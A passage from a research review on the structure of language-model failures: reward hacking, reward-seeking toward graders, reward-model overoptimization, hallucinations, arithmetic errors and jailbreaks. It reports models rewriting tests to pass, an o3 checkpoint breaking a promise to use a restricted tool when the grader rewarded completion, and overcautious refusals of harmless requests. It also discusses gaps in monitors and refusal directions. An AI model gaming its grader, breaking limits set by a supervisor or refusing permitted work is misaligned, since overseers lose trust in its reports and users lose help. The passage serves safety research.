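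When the models reasoned before answering, the signal changed differently over the course of the reasoning in each family. In Llama it was strongest near the start, then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late in the versions with 5% or 10% hacking examples but was more even in those with a higher share. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that checked only the opening tokens might work well on Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

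The same hacking examples therefore don't produce the same internal signature in every model. But the timing of a classifier's output doesn't show when the underlying mechanism operates, and Wilhelm and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model family. The classifiers also learned to recognize a version of the model rather than a hack, so they may partly respond to the style of the training data, which could become more noticeable at different points in different models. The comparison is also less direct than the LeetCode one because the exploits came from a ready-made data set rather than being discovered during training.

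Llama and Falcon showed a stronger signal with longer reasoning when 5% or 10% of the examples were hacks. The pattern was weaker or reversed in Qwen, and the versions trained only on ordinary instructions showed no such increase. Wilhelm and colleagues treat this as a correlation and don't claim that reasoning causes hacking.

### Hacks in plain sight

The LeetCode hack is also easy to find without looking inside the model. An attempt counts as a hack if it rewrites the test function, so a text search for that function's definition would catch it. Wu and Tang chose this set-up partly because the output shows unambiguously which attempts are hacks. Their labels come from the text, so no internal detector could beat a program that applies the same rule. They also acknowledge that restricting the model's permission to edit the tests would be simpler in practice.

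This objection probably applies to many hacks that emerge when tests give the reward. Training can reinforce only what the model already produces sometimes, and a crude hack is usually easier to find than a disguised one. A convincing fake solution takes work and may have no advantage over an honest solution that earns the same reward. So the hacks that spread are likely to be ones that a simple check can catch. Even if someone blocks the crude hack, training may lead to honest work instead of a subtler hack.

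Internal evidence is more useful when the output is hard to check. A developer can run a sorting program on new inputs, but has no such test for a medical summary or a long research report. Internal evidence could also help when the developer doesn't know what kind of hack to look for, since Wu and Tang needed no examples of hacking to compute their direction. But the AI judge didn't need examples either, so a fair test would use hacks that a judge can't recognize from the text. When a model acts directly on a computer, a warning halfway through could also prevent damage that a check at the end would only detect.

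The hardest case for output checks is a model that tries to get a high score from its grader but still produces good output. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, this model behaves identically to one that tries to do the task. There may be no hack to find until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to create that disagreement. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

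Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes wouldn't be reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on synthetic articles and textbooks that describe the grader's preferences as fact. They made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers some feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops, while another authority prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

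gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

If the copies use the compact style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Articles about a coding style might make the model use it more, regardless of whose preference the articles describe. Comparing two copies would largely cancel out this effect, because it would raise both rates.

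Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at several points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The gap changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities disagreed, so training did not make the model more responsive to authority in general.

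They also tested a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool.

| Point in training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the later point, the model broke its promise about as often before reading any of the articles as after learning that the grader rewards completion. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from learning the opposite. One explanation is that the model already assumed by then that graders reward completion. Its honesty after reading the other set of articles may also have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

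Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version had been trained to flatter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training on particular hacks can therefore make a model more sensitive to graders on tasks that involve no hacking.

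If a single disposition causes many different hacks, counting types of hack would not reveal it. A model might rewrite tests in one environment and pad its answers in another because of the same tendency to work out what the grader rewards. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't look for the part of the network responsible. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, since the same model might consider its grader when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

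The LeetCode models don't show clear signs of such a disposition. The direction for awareness of being evaluated became moderately more active in Phi as the model learned to hack, but its activity hardly changed in Llama. Rewriting the test function may have been only a habit that training rewarded.

Training on checkable answers also doesn't make every model more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The results may differ because OpenAI's run was longer or more varied, or because the models started out differently.

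### Many environments at once

Variety could matter because a trick that works in one environment gets reinforcement only there, while a general strategy gets it everywhere. The Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used makes the argument more exact. Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs have some trait, and the rest don't. In one training step, the covariance in the equation then reduces to

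change in p = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the factor by which the step multiplies the total probability of outputs with the trait, and ω₀ is the same factor for the rest. If outputs with the trait become 10% more likely relative to the others, a trait present in half of all outputs gains about 2.5 percentage points in a step. One present in 1% gains only 0.1 points.

The equation doesn't explain where ω comes from. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies why training on checkable rewards makes models less varied, derives an approximate answer. Leaving out noise and an extra weight on each output, a small training step of size η multiplies the probability of output i by 1 + ηf(i), where

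f(i) = average over training problems of Σ π(j)·K(i, j)·A(j)

The sum runs over the possible outputs j to each problem, where π(j) is the probability of output j and A(j) is its advantage. K(i, j) measures how much reinforcing j also raises the probability of i, which may be an answer to a different problem. If an exploit works in only one environment, K between it and successful outputs in other environments is near zero. K could be large across many environments for a general strategy such as "find out what the grader checks".

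A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in each environment a specific exploit initially makes up 1% of outputs and a general strategy 0.001%. Both earn one point, and everything else earns nothing. A fixed amount of training is divided equally among the environments. All of it would multiply the relative probability of a rewarded strategy by e¹², or about 160,000. The general strategy benefits from all the training, while each specific exploit benefits only from its own environment's share.

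| Environments | Specific exploit | General strategy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 7% | 58% | 35% |
| 10 | 1% | 61% | 37% |

With a single environment, the general strategy never becomes as common as the specific exploit, because it starts out 1,000 times rarer and grows no faster. With four, it is eight times as common, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the general strategy carries over fully from one environment to the next. It would need to keep about 77% of the benefit from training in the other three just to be as common as the specific exploit.

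Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why traits in general spread during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several reinforcement learning set-ups. For reward-seeking in particular, the toy model in *Physics of RL* gives an estimate of how much variety is needed to make up for a lower starting probability. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

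The o3 results fit the idea that a greater variety of training environments favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in a single run, so they showed that reward-seeking grew with more training, but not whether variety contributed. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model for equally long on different numbers of environments, then measure the grader gap in each.

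Even if variety favours general strategies, it may not favour just one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that do equally well in training. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or only so that training doesn't change its other goals. Either motivation would lead to the same actions when those actions are graded, so the reward can't select between them, and the grader gap can't be used to distinguish them. Redwood Research also doubts that training must produce any of these motivations, since some techniques can make the intended motivation score almost as well.

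## Do failures gather when the reward comes from a learned model?

Unit tests can't check whether a summary is good or a refusal is tactful. For tasks like these, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Unlike a set of tests, a reward model can give two acceptable answers different scores, and it overrates some habits more than others. The most overrated habit should then displace the others, according to the tilting formula.

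### Where the errors come from

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

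Many different scoring rules can explain the same choices. If people usually chose the more thorough answer, and thorough answers were usually longer, a rule that rewards length predicts almost the same choices as one that rewards thoroughness. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem reward misgeneralization and notes that it can persist even with plenty of data. The two rules give different scores to answers that are long but empty. Such answers may be rare in the original comparisons, but training a model to score highly under the length rule encourages it to write them.

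*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reward model usually stays fixed while the model it trains keeps changing, so it has to score text that is less and less like the text it learned from. The paper lists length, formatting, emojis and particular phrases among the features that models exploit.

Even a small bias could turn into a dominant habit. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for a needless apology, and 2% of answers contain one. Before training, this bias causes only small errors scattered over many prompts. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the tilting formula multiplies the odds of an apology by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the share of answers that contain one to 75%.

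In one real example, the failures are easy to recognize from the text alone. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes samples from a model that was trained too hard against one of its reward models. The summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. In the summary of a post about a colleague who watched Netflix all day, an employee "stubbornly postponees" a replacement. Several summaries end with a plea such as "pls halp". The bad summaries share phrases and even misspellings, although the posts had little in common. These few samples don't show how much of the model's output looked like this.

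### How far optimization can go

To measure the harm from optimizing against a reward model, researchers need a true score to compare with the model's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained "proxy" reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because real preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

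The proxy score almost always keeps rising, but the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning the gold score follows

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55. Larger proxies and more data helped but didn't remove the problem.

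*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an example from the far end of such a curve. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, a model named none and repeated "ensure compliance" and "ensure integrity". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to the original, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length wasn't the only exploit.

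More recent work asks how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gold score's improvement, which grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They treat the task as picking the best of many random draws when the comparisons are the only guide to which is best. The expected maximum of n normally distributed draws grows only as √(log n), so each extra comparison is worth less than the last.

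They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed √(log M). By that formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model. Their strongest selection, the best of 8,192 answers, corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8.

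These curves are averages, so a falling gold score doesn't show whether the bad answers resemble each other. Average task success can also rise while one specific failure becomes more common, as *CriticHack* (2026) found in robots trained with learned visual rewards.

### A space where hacked answers stand out

Miao and colleagues looked for hacked answers inside a reward model. They first changed how it learns, using a method called an information bottleneck. The reward model has to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, S, and compute the reward from that list alone. Training then aims to

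maximize I(S; Y) − λ·I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text and Y is the choice people made. The first term, the mutual information between S and Y, measures how much the list helps to predict the choice. The second measures how much other information the list contains about the text, and λ sets the penalty on that extra information.

The network produces an average and a spread for each number in the list, then computes the reward from a random draw. The penalty pulls all these distributions towards the same bell curve, so the network learns to tell two answers apart only if the difference helps predict people's choices enough to offset the penalty. But a misleading clue can also help predict those choices. If length predicts the recorded choices better than anything else in the text, the bottleneck will preserve information about length.

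The method worked well in a simulation with a gold model, even when Miao and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels. With a standard reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose, but with the bottleneck both kept rising.

Then they compared answers written before and after reinforcement learning. The lists for the earlier answers form a cloud with an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a new list s is relative to this cloud:

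D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Suppose each list has two unrelated numbers, both averaging 0, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, so D = 1. The point (0, 5) is closer to the centre by ordinary distance, but D = 5 because the second number is rarely that far from its average.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied this to four language models of 7 or 8 billion weights and 15 data sets in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers, which consistently had much larger distances than the other answers written after reinforcement learning. Those other answers stayed close to the original cloud. In a test on one model and data set, ordinary distance and cosine similarity didn't separate the hacked answers clearly. Like the point (0, 5), the hacked answers seem to differ from ordinary answers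 in ways that ordinary answers rarely differ from each other.

Miao and colleagues track hacking during training by measuring the share of new answers that lie too far from the original cloud to plausibly belong to it. The cutoff is the distance that only 1% of ordinary answers should exceed if the cloud is bell-shaped, about 3.03 in the two-number example. This share is the Mahalanobis outlier probability. With standard reward models, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

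They also used the distance D as a penalty, replacing the reward r with r − γD, where γ sets the penalty's strength. GPT-4 compared answers from models trained with and without this penalty, both using the bottleneck. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts: penalty won | Penalty lost | Harmlessness prompts: penalty won | Penalty lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
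| Llama3-8B | 25.8% | 20.8% | 43.6% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% | 19.4% | 42.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 19.6% |

The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained even with the bottleneck. On these prompts, the Llama 3 policy trained with the bottleneck alone lost slightly more often than it won against one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. For Qwen, the bottleneck alone lost by a wider margin. Adding the distance penalty made the bottleneck win more often than it lost for both models.

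### Does the structure belong to the failure or to the space?

Miao and colleagues describe this pattern as unique to the bottleneck. In standard reward models, they found that the outliers were more dispersed and didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers.

One explanation is that the hacks share a structure that standard reward models obscure. An attack on the adding network looks like noise until someone describes it in terms of frequencies, and the bottleneck might similarly describe hacked answers better. The other explanation is that the bottleneck creates the separation. It removes much of the variation among ordinary answers, so they form a tight cluster, and almost any strange text might land outside it.

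The first explanation has some support. The bottleneck model was trained only on preference data, without GPT-4's labels, so it wasn't explicitly trained to separate hacked answers. The separation also appeared for models trained against a standard reward model, whose training hadn't favored text that the bottleneck model scores unusually.

But outliers, which are answers unlike the original ones, needn't resemble each other. In the two-number example, (0, 5) and (0, −5) are the same distance away but in opposite directions. An outlier share of 30% could come from one habit or from thirty unrelated ones. The distance therefore detects hacking but doesn't measure how concentrated it is. Researchers could measure that by checking whether the hacked answers are displaced in the same direction, in both the bottleneck and a standard reward model.

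The labels make the comparison harder to interpret. GPT-4 worked from a list of known hacks: excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text. It could therefore have labelled a new kind of hack as normal, and a short list makes hacks from different models look alike. GPT-4 also labelled only answers written after reinforcement learning. If equally repetitive answers from the original model lay just as far out, distance would indicate repetitive text, whether or not optimization had produced it. GPT-4 judged the win rates too, so any bias it has could affect both results. The simulation with a gold model avoids that problem, but it only tests whether the bottleneck reduces hacking, so it doesn't show whether the outliers are hacks.

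Miao and colleagues also apply a further mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish, and they drop extreme answers from the original cloud to make it closer to bell-shaped. Trimming shrinks the cloud, so more new answers count as outliers. The rise in the outlier share during training is therefore more informative than the share at any one time.

The penalty's success shows only that the distance can identify hacks, as with the shortcut direction in the LeetCode models, so it doesn't settle the question either.

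Huang and colleagues found a related structure in the activations of the model being trained, without using a bottleneck. Pairs of answers with the same preference label had more similar activations than pairs with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Answers with more similar activations also tended to have closer rewards. The trained model's activations therefore contain information related to reward, but this result concerns good and bad answers in general and doesn't show that hacked answers form a separate group.

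### Naming what the exploits use

A distance shows that an answer is unusual but not why it scores well. SAE features could make the failure easier to understand, because researchers can read the text that activates each one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IR³* without access to the original reward model. Under the tilting formula, an answer's reward determines how much more probable training makes it, so they inferred the rewards from the change in the model's behaviour. They gave a new network sets of five answers, four written by the model before reinforcement learning and one written after, and trained it to pick out the one written after. Across five reward models, the network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards.

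Beigi and colleagues then trained an SAE on the new network's last layer before the score. Since the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, it splits almost exactly into contributions from separate features. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 adds 2 points. They flagged a feature if it added to the reward of known hacked answers and its average contribution to those answers was more than two standard deviations above normal.

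The 22 features flagged in models that had learned to pad their answers fall into four families: elaboration (8), restatement (6), needless caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). The 19 flagged in overcautious models fall into three: refusal phrases (7), hedging (7) and appeals to safety (5). The formula for the effective number of failure types gives about 3.6 families for the first group and 2.9 for the second, so the features are spread fairly evenly within each group. These counts don't measure how often the models used each feature.

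The total contribution of the flagged features detected hacked answers better than the proxy reward or a simple rule, such as checking length. The table gives each AUC, including those for a third set-up modelled on the gold and proxy experiments.

| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and proxy set-up | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
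| Overcaution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the models with a reward that subtracted the flagged features' contribution. The gap between the proxy and gold scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold score rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Overcautious models refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 90% of harmful ones. This is good evidence that the features matter, although a comparison with an equal number of random features would have strengthened it.

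The feature names are less reliable than the numbers. Beigi and colleagues named each feature by asking GPT-4o to summarize the 100 passages that activated it most, but they took those passages only from hacked answers. If every passage comes from a padded answer, "padding" is a likely summary whatever the feature responds to. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can't be used to find a kind of hack nobody suspects. The features belong to a reconstruction of the reward, so they don't locate the error in the original reward model or the learned behavior in the trained model.

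*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE directly to reward models and used GPT-4o to rate how relevant each feature was to safety. On 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time. The paper identified 32 features closely related to safety, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content. However, these features describe what the reward model is supposed to judge, not the errors that a model could exploit.

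*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for errors in two reward models that score mathematical reasoning one step at a time. The reward models were used to guide a language model's search for solutions rather than to train one. The language model proposed several next steps, and the search kept the partial solutions that scored highest. One step the search kept required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the reward model gave it a score of 0.973.

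Song and colleagues labelled steps as hacked if they were wrong but scored highly, then used a statistical test to find SAE features whose activity differed between hacked steps and the rest. To remove a feature's influence, they rescored each step with the feature set to a range of typical values, then averaged the scores, weighting each by how common its value was. This lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the others. Doing the same with random features had almost no effect on either group, so the result depends on which features they chose.

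The adjustment raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, averaged over six combinations of language model and reward model. Song and colleagues report that 49.5% of the errors in their experiments involved a hacked step. If that share holds for MATH, hacks were involved in wrong answers to about 21% of the problems before the adjustment. The adjustment corrected a net 2.9% of the problems, about one-seventh of that 21%. Either the chosen features account for only a small part of the hacking, or many solutions also contained other mistakes.

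Song and colleagues also didn't say what the chosen features represent. In the layer whose training they describe, about 3,600 SAE features were active at once, compared with 64 in the SAE that Shi and colleagues used. When so many are active, a single feature is less likely to have its own meaning. Song and colleagues suspect that the reward models respond to things like stylistic phrases and step length, but they didn't test whether the features they found track either one.

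## Are natural failures any more scattered?

Attacks and reward hacks often share features, directions or habits. This is weak evidence that optimization makes failures more structured if ordinary mistakes share just as much. Ding and colleagues are among the few researchers who have measured both kinds of failure in the same model. Others have traced natural failures without comparing them with attacks, and several of these failures have a clear structure even though nobody searched for them.

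### Inventing an answer

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or state something false as if they knew it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a stand-in for part of the network, built from 30 million features, and used it to map which features activated or suppressed which others on a given prompt. They then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

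Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked about Batkin in a chat, it responded with an apology for being unable to find a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features produces this apology. These features seem to be active by default in every chat, and unfamiliar names activate them further. If the user asks about someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

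The model can hallucinate when it recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating the same features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

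This failure can be located and interpreted, since removing the features stopped one hallucination and activating them caused another. But one traced hallucination can't show how many others have the same cause. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to describe. They also had to change the features by large amounts, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

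### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a common cause of many hallucinations among a network's neurons, the individual units in its layers. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to reliably predict when a model would hallucinate, even in settings unlike the ones used to find them. Intervening on these neurons also changed how readily the model went along with users. Hallucinations therefore seemed to be concentrated in a very small part of the network.

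*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) later confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations. Suppressing them also changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the evidence didn't support the stronger claim that the behaviour is located in these particular neurons.

The problem comes from how researchers choose the neurons. They fit a linear detector with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Suppose ten neurons carry nearly the same signal. One or two of them are enough for the detector, so the penalty removes the rest, and the list comes out short even though the signal is widespread. The follow-up found that the chosen neurons represented larger correlated groups. It tested three question-answering data sets, and no neuron was chosen for all three.

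Hallucinations on different data sets might still share a direction, because separate fits can select different representatives of the same group. But for now, researchers can detect and influence these natural failures without being able to pin them to a specific small part of the network. Studies of optimized failures could have the same problem, since any sparse detector can make a spread-out signal look compact.

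### Errors in sums

Addition errors are easier to study because researchers know every step of the correct calculation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) uses a simple model of one common error, a mistake at what the paper calls a "close carry". It treats these mistakes as independent, each with probability p, so the chance of getting all n close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 15, the chance of at least one mistake is 54%.

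The paper tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many carries the model got right before its first mistake. Some language models fitted the coin-flip pattern well, although several were more accurate at the final carry. If particular problems had been harder for these models, the errors would have clustered in those problems. So the errors are mostly of one type, but their locations look random.

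Someone trying to make such a model fail could choose sums with more close carries. This would make failures more common without changing their mechanism, so optimized failures can have the same structure as natural ones and differ only in frequency.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined the activations of a model adding three numbers. A column containing 7, 8 and 9 sums to 24, and a carry of 1 from the column to its right makes 25, so the model should write 5. If it writes 4, it may have added the column wrongly or left out the carry. A probe on the last layer could usually recover the correct column sum, which suggests that most errors come from the carry. Those errors clustered around boundaries in the activations, while the minority that came from a wrong column sum had far less structure.

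Even on a single task, most natural failures can be structured while the rest are scattered. A search for failures would probably exploit the weakness easiest to trigger and rarely find the others. The optimized failures would then look more concentrated than the natural ones, even if the same mechanism caused most of both.

Sun and colleagues found that their probes, trained on plain sums, also worked on word problems that the model solved step by step. Using the probes to choose which steps the model should retry improved accuracy and changed few correct answers. The activations behind arithmetic errors must therefore have something in common across the two settings.

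### Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) traced another well-known mistake to a single layer. Llama-3.1-8B answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but gave the right answer in a simpler format. Copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from the working format into the failing one corrected the answer, while doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the other direction caused the error.

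In the failing format, the formatting tokens supplied about 76% of the layer's attention output, compared with 59% in the working format. This resembles the way GCG suffixes dominate attention at the template tokens. But when Sandoval varied the share between 40% and 60%, the error didn't change, so the high share seems to be a symptom here. A high share of attention doesn't by itself identify a cause, whether or not a search produced the failure.

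The location is less certain than the paper's success rate of 1,000 out of 1,000 suggests. Sandoval repeated one question with no randomness in the model's choice of words, so the trials were hardly independent. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked on one of them. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the two formats. It reports that only even-numbered attention heads can repair the error, which is hard to explain because a head's number is just a label.

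### Wrong turns in long reasoning

Models that reason at length produce more text for researchers to examine. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) split the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model on competition mathematics into short segments. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked each segment that introduced an error preventing a correct answer, which located the failure in the text but not in the network. The errors often came early, and the steps after them were usually coherent with one another. Signs of uncertainty appeared near the errors, and the model could sometimes recover if it generated a new continuation from the same point.

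Scherbakov and colleagues measured two of their concept directions related to uncertainty in Qwen3-8B as it worked on 198 difficult science questions and 500 mathematics problems. They took measurements across 50 equal parts of each run of reasoning. Runs that ended in right and wrong answers started at similar levels. Those that ended in right answers then stayed less uncertain and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the others remained uncertain.

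Wrong answers to hundreds of different questions therefore share a recognizable pattern in the activations. But difficult questions could make the model both uncertain and wrong, even if uncertainty doesn't cause the errors. Comparing right and wrong runs on the same question would remove most of that effect. In another experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues, coding agents worked on tasks with tests they couldn't pass. Activations in all three models shifted towards fear as the failures accumulated, so a direction can respond to failure as well as contribute to it.

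The published cases may make both natural failures and attacks look more structured than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up the ones they managed to trace. Nobody has yet compared the effective number of mechanisms in a large random sample of a model's natural failures with the number in a sample of optimized failures that show the same bad behaviour.

### Ordinary harmful requests

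Jailbreaks make such a comparison easier because a model can give a harmful answer with or without an optimized suffix. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied 265 ordinary harmful requests in 14 categories, from violence to financial crime. For each request, they identified small groups of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and intervened on them to see whether the answer became more harmful.

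It did so in 17.4% of about 10,300 trials, compared with 6.0% when they rewrote the requests to be harmless and intervened on the same features. For several categories of harm, the effective interventions were mostly in layers 14 to 25. Much of the structure therefore appeared without an optimized suffix.

That location is broad, however, since layers 14 to 25 are 12 of the model's 26 layers. The features were also largely specific to each request, so the requests mainly had a range of layers in common. In a version of Gemma with 9 billion weights, the interventions had much less effect, and they worked better in the early and middle layers than in the one late layer tested. Das and colleagues also intervened to produce harm, which shows that the features can contribute to a harmful answer, but not that they caused the harmful answers the model gave without intervention.

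Some of the features have puzzling labels. One effective group for a financial-crime request included features labeled as weather forecasts, graphics programming and mathematical scales. The labels may be wrong, or the intervention may work by disturbing the model in a way that has little to do with what the features represent. A comparison with random groups of features would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Das and colleagues didn't include one.

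### How much the features can show

Random features are a hard baseline for SAEs in general to beat. An SAE has an encoder that turns an activation into features and a decoder that turns the features back into an activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze one of these parts at random values and trained the rest. When they put the reconstructed activations back into a language model, its predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point performed about as well as the fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better.

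They also tested how well the five most useful features could detect a concept in text. The partly random SAEs were only 3–8% worse than the trained ones. A detector built from SAE features can therefore work well even if many of those features don't correspond to anything the model uses. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features, single concepts split across several features, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

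This weakens evidence that relies on counting or labelling features, for both natural and optimized failures. Attacks on LLaVA-NeXT changed hundreds of features, but that result might differ with another dictionary, and so might the overlap between suffixes. Running the same counts on a partly random SAE would show how much the results depend on the learned features. Interventions with random controls, such as those of Song and colleagues, are more reliable. The experiments that blocked attention from GCG suffixes don't use an SAE, and neither do Scherbakov and colleagues' concept directions.

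### A refusal that training installed

Better evidence about jailbreaks comes from studying refusal, which normally prevents them. Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models each had a single direction in their activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals of 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced them. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. They compare this with other research in which the directions that control refusal form a cone, a range of directions rather than a single line. A defender who monitored only one direction could miss an attack that worked through another.

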